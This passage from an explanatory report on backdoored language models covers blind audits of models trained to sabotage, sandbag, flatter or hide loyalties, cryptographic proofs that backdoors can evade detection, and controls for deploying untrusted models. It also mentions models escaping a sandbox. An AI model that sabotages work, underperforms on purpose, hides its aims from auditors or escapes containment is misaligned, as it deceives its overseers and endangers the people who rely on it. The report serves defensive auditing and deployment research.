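| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean anchor and prompts close to the trigger | 9 billion weights | Subjects close to the trigger |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | The base model and examples with the trigger | 0.36 billion weights | A feature that responds to the trigger |
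| Reading the weights | The base model and at least five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion weights | One token of the trigger |

Every method in the table except the probe compares the suspect model with a clean one, and so did the analysis of weight distributions that detected SilentCall. This is reasonable when the suspect is an adapter or a fine-tuned copy, such as BadSeek or the DeepSeek model built on Llama, because the auditor can download the original model and study only what has changed.

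A model that an untrusted developer trained from scratch has no such original. The developer may have published an earlier version, but if both versions have the same backdoor, subtracting one from the other will cancel it out. Some developers also publish the model from before the final training. Comparing it with the finished model can show what the final training added, but not what the model had already learned from the pretraining data.

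Activation-matched fine-tuning comes closest to solving this problem, because the anchor doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base and could even come from another model family. In principle, an auditor could train an American model to imitate a Chinese one. But two companies' models differ for many innocent reasons, including what they refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate such differences from tampering. When they looked for censorship, prompts on sensitive subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones in a Qwen model and 0.9 in a DeepSeek model, while most of the backdoors scored much higher.

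The auditor also has to fine-tune a whole model for each suspect, and few firms could afford to do that with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Blind audits

Most of these methods come from researchers who knew what they had planted. In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran an early example in March 2025, using a model that had been trained to conceal its aim of exploiting flaws in the way training rewards answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Access to the model's internals could help. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can recover hidden aims of this kind, whereas asking the model about them never worked under realistic conditions.

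Human audits are slow, and a team cannot repeat one once it knows the answer, so researchers have built AI agents to do the searching. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of test conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench tests such agents on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team planted each behaviour once with example conversations and once with documents that describe it. They then trained two versions of each model not to confess, each by a different method, which gave 56 models.

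An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses the agent could make at the end was right. With only an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI model to write many opening fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued without the chat template. Having the investigated model write the user's messages gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answer gave 51.6%.

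Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they don't read the weights or activations. But using them requires control over the exact text that goes into the model. Someone who runs the model locally has that control, but a company that rents access to a model may not.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with the chat window alone. One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence, so a better investigator might do more with the same tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions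 about puzzles and code.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which group that model resembles.

Most of these behaviours are easier to find than a backdoor. A model that flatters everyone will do so in the first conversation. The positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers is closer to a backdoor, because it depends on who the user is, and the agent rarely found it by chatting with the model. When the agent had the model write the user's messages instead, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same leak of training data. AuditBench also has no clean models, so its success rates don't show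 how often an auditor would wrongly flag one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from innocent ones. A team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two deliberately did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had harmless quirks to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours of working time to test the models and probe their activations, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one model, but quirks such as double negatives also triggered them.

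The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example from a test restored the password-locked models' full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But training also improved some of the normal models, and the auditors' final score was two out of five, slightly worse than guessing. The password-locked models should have been easier to catch than a backdoored one, because they performed badly unless given the password, so the bad behaviour was already in the auditors' test results.

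*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its own internal work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to judge the results classified all five models correctly. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence in individual conversations was lost in its summaries and averages. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

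The models were supposed to sabotage only work for Anthropic, which made that work a kind of trigger. But the auditors were testing the models on exactly that kind of work, and the sabotage also spread to some unrelated coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the models to hide what they were doing, and one model wrote in its reasoning about its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

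The test by Lamerton and Roger is closer to what a deployer would face. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

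The auditors' tools included asking the model direct questions, writing the start of its answers, and having it write both sides of a conversation. None of these exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician it served, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor did know the politician, no tool exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent that didn't know the politician also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals. Lamerton and Roger didn't try probes or other methods that use the weights, which might have done better.

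Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for anything worrying, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although with more false alarms. At that share, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. If only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, the chance would be 1%, and the auditor would have to check far more of the data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't check any of its training data.

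## Can a backdoor be made that no audit would find?

The audits described so far might have gone better with more time, better tools or access to the training data. Cryptographers have asked whether a backdoor could defeat every practical audit, including ones nobody has invented yet. They have proved that it could for some kinds of model, if certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. Most of these models are classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories, so applying the proofs to a language model that can run shell commands takes some care.

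### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that later work uses. It amounts to a game. Someone secretly tosses a coin, and either trains a model honestly or uses the attacker's procedure, which also produces a secret key for triggering the backdoor. A tester receives the model and has to decide which it is. The tester's advantage is:

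advantage = | P(answers "backdoored" | backdoored) − P(answers "backdoored" | honest) |

A tester who answers "backdoored" for 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1 and is right 55% of the time. Random guessing has an advantage of 0.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. If n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of the key, this means that for every fixed power c:

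advantage < 1/n^c, once n is large enough

An advantage of 1/n² isn't negligible, because it is always larger than 1/n³. An advantage of 2^−n is negligible, and at n = 100 it is already below 10^−30. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so it can't try every possible key.

A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box tester can also read all the weights. Undetectability against either tester is computational, meaning that honest and backdoored models may differ as long as nobody can find the difference in a feasible time. Statistical undetectability requires honest and backdoored training to produce almost the same distribution of models, so that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart.

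### A trigger that only the key-holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the final digits of the amount requested.

It can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that honest developers use to sign their files. The company keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into the model. If w is the application, y the decision the company wants and s a string of digits hidden in unimportant details, the altered model M behaves like this:

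M(w, y, s) = y if s is a valid signature of (w, y)  
M(w, y, s) = the ordinary decision otherwise

This model differs from the original only on applications that contain a valid signature. To find one, the bank would have to forge a signature without the secret key, which signatures are designed to make infeasible. The bank will almost certainly see only ordinary decisions, however many test applications it sends. Even a collection of applications that had triggered the backdoor wouldn't help it make a new one.

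Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, though checking the signatures added a lot of computation.

In the 2022 paper's design, the signature check is an undisguised extra piece of network that runs beside the original one. An auditor who reads the weights may notice it and refuse the model. But they couldn't trigger the backdoor to demonstrate what it does, because the weights contain only the public key.

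A similar backdoor exists for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient search can make the payload appear, even with full access to the weights, although an inspection might still reveal that something is there. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss this backdoor, because writing it directly into the weights leaves no memorised training examples to find.

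### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. In a random Fourier features network, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the weights w of the final layer:

M(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and the sign of the sum is the decision, such as approve or reject. The attacker picks a secret list k and then chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or 3.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input x. For example, suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, so the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, adding k raises the 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. The same happens to every term in the sum, so the decision flips.

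Anyone who knew the key k could quickly check the weights, because the values of gᵢ · k would cluster at evenly spaced points instead of spreading out smoothly. In other directions, the values look like ordinary random numbers. Finding the right direction without the key is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient way to solve it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on being hard when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers.

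The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used at the start, not the training data or the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data varies slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few of its coordinates.

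Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first of these networks with ordinary scientific software. The key flipped 87% of decisions at first, and more than 99% after they changed one setting. A random fake key flipped about half, as chance would produce. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored network from a clean one. These results show that the mechanism works, but not that the backdoor is undetectable at this size, because the inputs had at most 128 numbers and, as they note, nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard when it is that small.

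Although the backdoor is well hidden, it gives its owner little advantage over other attackers. The trigger is always the same k, so anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to find k and use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find changes that fool this network even more strongly.

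### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers far more networks by changing what counts as an honest model. Its honest developer trains a network in any way and then obfuscates it, perhaps to protect trade secrets, by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size an obfuscated program came from.

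The theorem assumes that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist. If they do, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any network produced this way, and nobody can detect it efficiently, even with all the weights. The attacker chooses what the backdoor makes the network output, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Obfuscation fixes the main weakness of the signature backdoor, which was that someone reading the weights might see the signature check.

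An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a number, but text has no such digits. To extend the backdoor to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

Bogdanov and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They write that the obfuscation is still far from practical, and that in their theorem even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. Developers don't release language models in this form, and a buyer could refuse an obfuscated one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary open-weight model could hide such a backdoor.

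### Three constructions from 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues' own result is the only one here that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that turns n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers.

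The attacker picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of the first layer at random from those whose product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input barely changes what the later layers receive, so the model gives almost the same output for two different inputs. This could cause false matches or missed ones in a system that compares images. A random matrix of this shape normally has many such lists already, so planting one more hardly changes the matrix's statistics, and finding any such list is very hard.

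The theorem limits any tester's advantage to roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof of this bound doesn't assume that any problem is hard. An assumption about lattices is needed only to show that other people can't find equally good collisions. However, √(m/n) isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a tester can nearly reach it by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights. For the bound to be 1%, n would have to be about 10,000 times m. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 numbers (n) to 256 (m), which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. The theorem guarantees very little at that size, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for later work.

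Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, worked with models that people use in practice, though only image classifiers. They added a faint signal to a few columns of weights in a trained model's last layers and covered that signal with random noise. A small change to an image then makes the model choose the attacker's category. On one standard set of images, this worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Across all the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing.

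They also prove that telling the backdoored model from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. But the clean model in this theorem is a copy of the original with noise added to its weights, and Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce such a model. An auditor who had the original could see at once that somebody had changed the weights. The backdoored models were also about 1.5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a buyer might notice. The theorem doesn't rule out such clues, because it describes what happens as the layers grow and doesn't limit what a tester can do with a model of a given size.

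Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison, but they don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. Any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must have some internal direction along which the two differ. They find such a direction, strengthen it slightly in the output layer, and compute a change to the image that pushes the model along that direction, making the model mistake one category for another. The attack worked on two common types of image classifier. They tried five defences, and none disabled it without ruining the model. They conjecture that nobody can detect the backdoor, because it is difficult to distinguish two distributions of weights when neither is known.

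If every trained network has directions an attacker could exploit, an auditor who found one would learn nothing about whether anyone had tampered with the model. The French-writing feature in Gaperon was ambiguous in the same way.

The results differ in what they hide, and from whom:

| Construction | Models | Payload | Who can't detect it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Any chosen decision | Efficient testers who can only query | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
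| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random weights | A changed decision | Efficient testers with the weights | Proof, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Any chosen output | Efficient testers with the weights | Proof, if obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Nearly equal outputs for different inputs | Any tester, apart from a small advantage | Proof, with no hardness assumption for the hiding |
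| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | A chosen category | Efficient testers with the weights | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard and clean models are noisy |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | One category mistaken for another | Possibly efficient testers with the weights | Conjecture and experiments |

### From a changed label to a stolen password

The backdoors that stay hidden from someone reading ordinary, unobfuscated weights all do simpler things than SilentCall's hidden tool call. They flip a decision, push an image into another category, or make two outputs match. The same arithmetic that hides these effects also produces them.

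A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so changing one token is a bit like changing a label. But a command needs many correct tokens in a row, and each one depends on those before it. An attacker might use cryptography to hide only the switch and train the harmful behaviour in the usual way. But that training would leave its own marks in the weights, which the theorems don't cover.

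Two of the white-box proofs also depend on random weights that training never changes, but developers of large language models normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training every layer.

The theorems also don't mean that the backdoors in earlier experiments are undetectable. Most of those came from poisoned training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such methods would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. The theorems describe the best a skilled attacker could do with certain models, not what a typical attacker does.

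A real auditor often has no clean model for comparison, and in that respect is worse off than the tester in the game, who knows exactly what the honest training procedure is.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

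The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and is wrong on a scattered 15% of inputs. You need 27 + 45, but this may be one of the sums it gets wrong. You can pick a random number, such as 60, and ask for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60, which should give 87 and 85. You then ask for 87 + 85, which should give 72, the correct answer. The program never receives the original sum. If you repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of an error becomes tiny.

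The same trick works on a model when the true answers follow a simple pattern. If they lie on a straight line, and the model gives 120 at 40 and 210 at 70, the answer at 50 must be 150, even if an attacker has corrupted the model's output there. When the model takes many input numbers, the defender queries it at two random points on a line through the input that matters, works out the answer from those, repeats this with new points and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input numbers, but the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers.

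Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that such methods work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check, but the attacker can choose its answers on the rest. The defender doesn't need the model's weights. For a task such as summarizing contracts, however, nobody knows a formula that computes the correct summary of one contract from summaries of random others. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work on real systems.

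Other defences give weaker guarantees. One analysed in the 2022 paper is smoothing, in which the defender averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with different random noise added. This cancels any backdoor whose trigger is a much smaller change than the noise, but more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a bigger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input.

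Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Ordinary examples never activate the check in the signature backdoor, so in most versions fine-tuning should not change the weights that carry it out. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network immune to fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of the network by majority vote, so a small change to any single weight never affects the result and the training software makes no adjustments. A firm that fine-tuned such a model would at least notice that the training had no effect. There is no comparable proof for the white-box backdoors, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened theirs in some set-ups but not in others.

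### What do the theorems rule out?

If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test that reads a model's weights can reliably separate clean models from backdoored ones for all models. The signature result applies to every kind of classifier, but only when the auditor can query the model and not read its weights.

Tests for one particular kind of model, or for particular backdoors, remain possible, which is why Microsoft's scanner can work. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary language model can be hidden from every efficient method of inspecting its weights, but no existing test can show that such a model has no hidden backdoor.

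The developer could also provide cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box backdoors in their paper tamper only with those numbers. This approach suits a customer who specifies the training and only rents the computers, but it is much harder to use when the developer chooses the method and keeps it secret, as most developers of open-weight models do.

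Finally, the theorems apply to a model being tested, not to a system where someone is using the backdoor. Collins and colleagues note that an attacker who keeps adding the same k to different inputs could leave a pattern in the logs, even if testers find nothing in the weights. An agent program can also block a harmful tool call even if nobody finds the trigger.

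## How can a model that no audit can clear be deployed at acceptable risk?

A deployer who can't prove that a model's weights are clean can still control what the model can do. A backdoored agent can leak data only if it can access a secret, has a tool that can send data, has a route out and faces no effective check on its calls. Eliminating any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Avijit Ghosh, the lead technical AI policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". Ghosh pointed to an agent's permissions and to sandboxes, which isolate its actions from other systems.

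A rough formula shows why this helps:

expected loss = P(backdoor) × P(trigger arrives) × P(payload gets past the controls) × damage

An audit tries to estimate the first factor but can't do so reliably. The deployer has much more influence over the last two. Suppose the software company puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and the chance that its trigger arrives within a year at 20%, and that the theft of the company's cloud keys would cost $10 million. If every attempt succeeds without controls, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 × $10 million, or $20,000 a year. If limits on outgoing traffic stop nine attempts in ten, and narrower keys reduce the damage to $500,000, the expected loss falls to $100 a year. Even if a backdoor were ten times as likely as the company thought, the expected loss with these controls would be $1,000 a year.

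All these numbers are invented, and "nine in ten" is the least reliable, because a control that stops most malware may not stop a payload designed to get around it.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The software company's agent has the passwords and keys to all the company's code and cloud accounts. To fix a failing test, it only needs to read one project and propose a change. The company can instead give it a key that works only for that project and expires after an hour. If a payload sends this key to a stranger, the stranger gets at most an hour's access to one project.

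Somebody has to run the system that issues such keys, and some tasks will fail because the agent lacks a permission. The quick fix is to add the permission, so narrow keys tend to become broad unless someone reviews them. A short lifetime also does little against an automated attacker, who can use a key within seconds. The company can keep the key away from the agent by having a separate program hold it and add it to permitted requests. The agent then has no key to leak, but it can still misuse the permitted requests. It also has to read the source code to do its work, and that code is itself a secret.

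Running the agent on a separate, temporary machine protects everything else the company owns. The machine holds a copy of the project, and the company wipes it when the task is finished. A payload that deletes files destroys only the copy, and one that records the user's commands captures nothing. A separate machine takes longer to set up, and the agent can't use the files and programs on the programmer's laptop. Using one also doesn't protect against harmful code that the company copies back into its product.

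Sandboxes can have flaws too. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when two OpenAI models escaped from a test sandbox through a vulnerability, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). A company should therefore keep nothing valuable on the same network as the sandbox and store its backups where none of the agent's keys work.

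### Limiting and watching what leaves

A firewall can block all outgoing connections, whatever the reason for them, except those to a short list of approved destinations, such as the company's own code server. Cohere's sandbox blocked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload to Beijing, as Wes notes, and Cohere didn't need to know whether a backdoor or confusion had caused it.

The list takes work to maintain, because programmers regularly need new software packages and documentation. If it includes a public site where anyone can open an account, the attacker may use an account there to collect the data. An internal, read-only copy of the packages the company uses avoids much of this problem. The operator should also restrict name lookup to approved destinations and log every request, as Haryati and Zychlinski recommend, because a machine that can look up any name on the internet can send data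 out through those lookups even when ordinary web traffic is blocked.

A company can easily plant a decoy secret, such as a fake password or key, where the agent can find it, and set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use it. No legitimate task requires the decoy, so the alarm can reveal a theft even if nobody knows what triggers the backdoor. But it goes off only after the data has left, and by then the thief may have real secrets as well. It can't detect a backdoor that makes the agent delete files or write insecure code. It also doesn't show whether a backdoor caused the theft, because an injected instruction on a web page could have done the same.

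Logs don't stop anything either, but they can help solve the auditor's hardest problem, which is finding a backdoor's trigger. If a backdoor activates, the trigger is probably in the text the model received just before. A company that recorded the exact text, the model file and the settings can replay the incident, removing parts of the input to see when the behaviour stops. Check Point could replay the Qwen upload only because Cohere had kept and published the record.

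The agent must not be able to edit its own logs, and someone has to read them. The logs will also contain any contracts, code and passwords that passed through the model, which makes them worth stealing.

### What a person should check

Together AI's advice to have a person confirm irreversible actions is practical only if such actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls a day. Approving all of them at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, and after the first hundred harmless calls the reviewer would probably start approving them without reading. If only 2% of the calls are irreversible and need approval, the reviewer has ten to check and can spend several minutes on each.

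Deleting data, making payments and changing who has access to an account clearly belong on the list of actions that need approval. Sending data outside the company does too, because nobody can recall a copy once it has left. A monitor like the one that caught SilentCall's hidden calls could flag other suspicious requests for approval. Approval still fails when the reviewer doesn't understand the command, or when the command runs a script the agent wrote earlier and the request shows only the script's name.

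Generated code needs a review that doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. Asking the model to be careful isn't enough, because the gap between customers that Luria describes in Qwen3-Coder's code remained when the prompt asked for secure code. Booz Allen's researchers found flaws in generated code with fairly traditional methods, including software that scans code for known mistakes, even though the company's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* argues that traditional tools can't catch flaws like these. One of the researchers compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar and no secret gate. Scanners, attack tests and experienced reviewers can all find that kind of weakness, though none finds every flaw.

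Reviewing the code takes up some of the time the model saved. A company can concentrate on the parts that handle logins, encryption and private data, where a flaw does the most damage, and accept a higher risk elsewhere. Booz Allen's researchers think ordinary developers often mention the customer in their prompts. A company can leave the name out, since Qwen3-Coder can't respond to a name it isn't given, but the name may still appear in the project's files, and omitting it doesn't protect against other triggers.

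### The two deployments compared

The law firm's summariser has no tools and no network connection, so nearly all of these measures are irrelevant to it. Its remaining risk is that a lawyer believes a false or incomplete summary.

This could happen without a backdoor. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". If a client's asylum claim depends on what happened there in 1989, the model's summary might leave out the central fact and still read well. The lawyer would also get no warning from the model, because the omission comes from its training.

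Random spot checks catch common faults but usually miss targeted ones. If lawyers check one summary in ten and a fault affects 50 summaries, they have a 99.5% chance of checking at least one of the 50. If an opponent's letter triggers a single false summary, the lawyers have a 90% chance of missing it. The firm should therefore choose which summaries to check by what is at stake, and read the original document whenever a decision depends on what it says.

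Software can help with the rest. If a contract has 42 numbered clauses, a simple program can check that the summary has an entry for each one, but not whether the entries are accurate. A second model from an unrelated developer could summarise the same contract, and a lawyer could review any differences. That doubles the computing cost, and both models may make the same accidental mistake.

The coding agent can steal data, delete files and write insecure code, and no single measure covers all three. Limits on outgoing traffic only help against theft, and backups only help recover deleted files, so insecure code needs a separate measure.

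| | Law firm's summariser | Software company's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining harms | Omitted or false statements in summaries | Theft of code and keys, deletion, insecure code in the product |
| Most useful measures | Original documents beside the summaries, clause checks, a second model for important contracts | Narrow keys, temporary machine, approved destinations, decoys, logs, approvals, independent code review |
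| What could still go wrong | A lawyer in a hurry trusts the summary | The agent leaks code through an approved site, or a reviewer misses a flaw |
| A careful operator's decision | Use it to find and sort documents, but not as the only basis for advice | Let it propose changes to a copy of the code, but keep it away from cloud accounts and customer data |

The software company might reasonably decide that the controls cost more than a better-trusted model would. The law firm has less reason to switch, because it should check important summaries whichever model wrote them.

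### Would a different model be safer?

Using an open-weight model from a trusted developer largely removes the risk that the developer planted a backdoor. The buyer gives up some quality, because the best open-weight models are currently Chinese. Outsiders could still plant a backdoor, because any developer may collect poisoned text from the web. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes this as a problem with AI technology, not with China.

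Outsiders can already influence trusted developers' models through that route. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can affect how models answer questions about China. Eddie Yang, one of its lead researchers, said in a UC San Diego account that small changes to the training data produced systematically different answers to the same political question. This is bias rather than a backdoor, but someone could plant a trigger through the same public web pages.

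Topic-dependent refusals aren't unique to Chinese models either. According to Fortune, Meta's Oversight Board found a similar pattern in American models. Those built by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to criticise governments that restrict political speech over twice as often as they declined to criticise those of freer countries.

The seller's nationality may also be a poor guide to where the weights came from. Luria writes that Cursor built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, and that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built its new legal model on Kimi too. A law firm that bought Harvey's model to avoid Chinese weights would get them anyway.

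Using a closed model on its maker's servers reverses the trade-offs of local deployment. The maker can repair a bad version for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues add that companies usually develop closed models more centrally, so fewer strangers have a chance to alter them. But the maker also receives the customer's prompts, which the law firm wanted to avoid, and the customer can't inspect the weights or activations.

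A closed model can still do harm on the customer's machines if an agent program there runs the model's tool calls. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face came from a well-known American developer, and nobody has suggested that they had a planted backdoor. A customer who switches to a closed model would still need most of the controls on the agent.

If the training data were published, anyone who saw a model behave oddly when given a certain phrase could search the data for that phrase, which neither of these options allows. Searching without a suspected phrase is much harder. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. If all the documents were about the same length, a reviewer reading at random would need to go through almost 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software could scan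 them all, but someone would first have to specify what to look for.

Few buyers have this option, because notable open releases rarely come with their training data. Publishing the data also helps attackers a little, because they can see which sources a developer uses and what its filters let through.

### What can records of a model's origin prove?

A record of a model's origin can go further than a signature and name the base model, the datasets, the training software and everyone who modified the weights. With such a record, a customer would know that a legal product descends from Kimi. If someone later found a backdoor in one model, other companies could check whether their models shared its ancestor. Records would also help with accountability, which Casper and colleagues say is harder to establish when a model has passed through many hands.

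However, outsiders must trust the developer to keep an accurate record. A checksum can prove that a published dataset hasn't changed since the developer recorded it, but not that the developer trained on that dataset alone. An outsider could repeat the training to check, but few could afford this for a large model, and small differences between chips could keep the two sets of weights from matching exactly. A cryptographic proof of training would be more convincing, if the developer were willing and able to provide one. Even an accurate record may describe a poisoned model, because an honest developer may not know what someone has hidden in a dataset.

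### Bans, labels, ratings and tests

Booz Allen wants the US government to ban untrusted models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure. It argues that a model that "cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable" should not be used there, and that insecure code becomes very hard to trace once developers have built it into a product. It also wants cheaper American models, because price is the main reason developers choose Chinese ones.

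Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, but a ban doesn't necessarily require any. A government agency is an obvious target and can usually buy another model, so it may reasonably refuse the risk. But no existing test can prove that a large language model has no backdoor, so a rule requiring such proof would also exclude American models if officials applied it literally. If they applied it only to Chinese models, they would be judging models by their country of origin.

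Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against a general ban. People can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, so the government couldn't enforce one. A ban could also cover thousands of modified models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Fedasiuk would instead have companies disclose where they process users' data and let customers find out where a product's base model came from. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against models that process data on servers within reach of foreign adversaries. Models on American cloud services would have to pass minimum safety tests.

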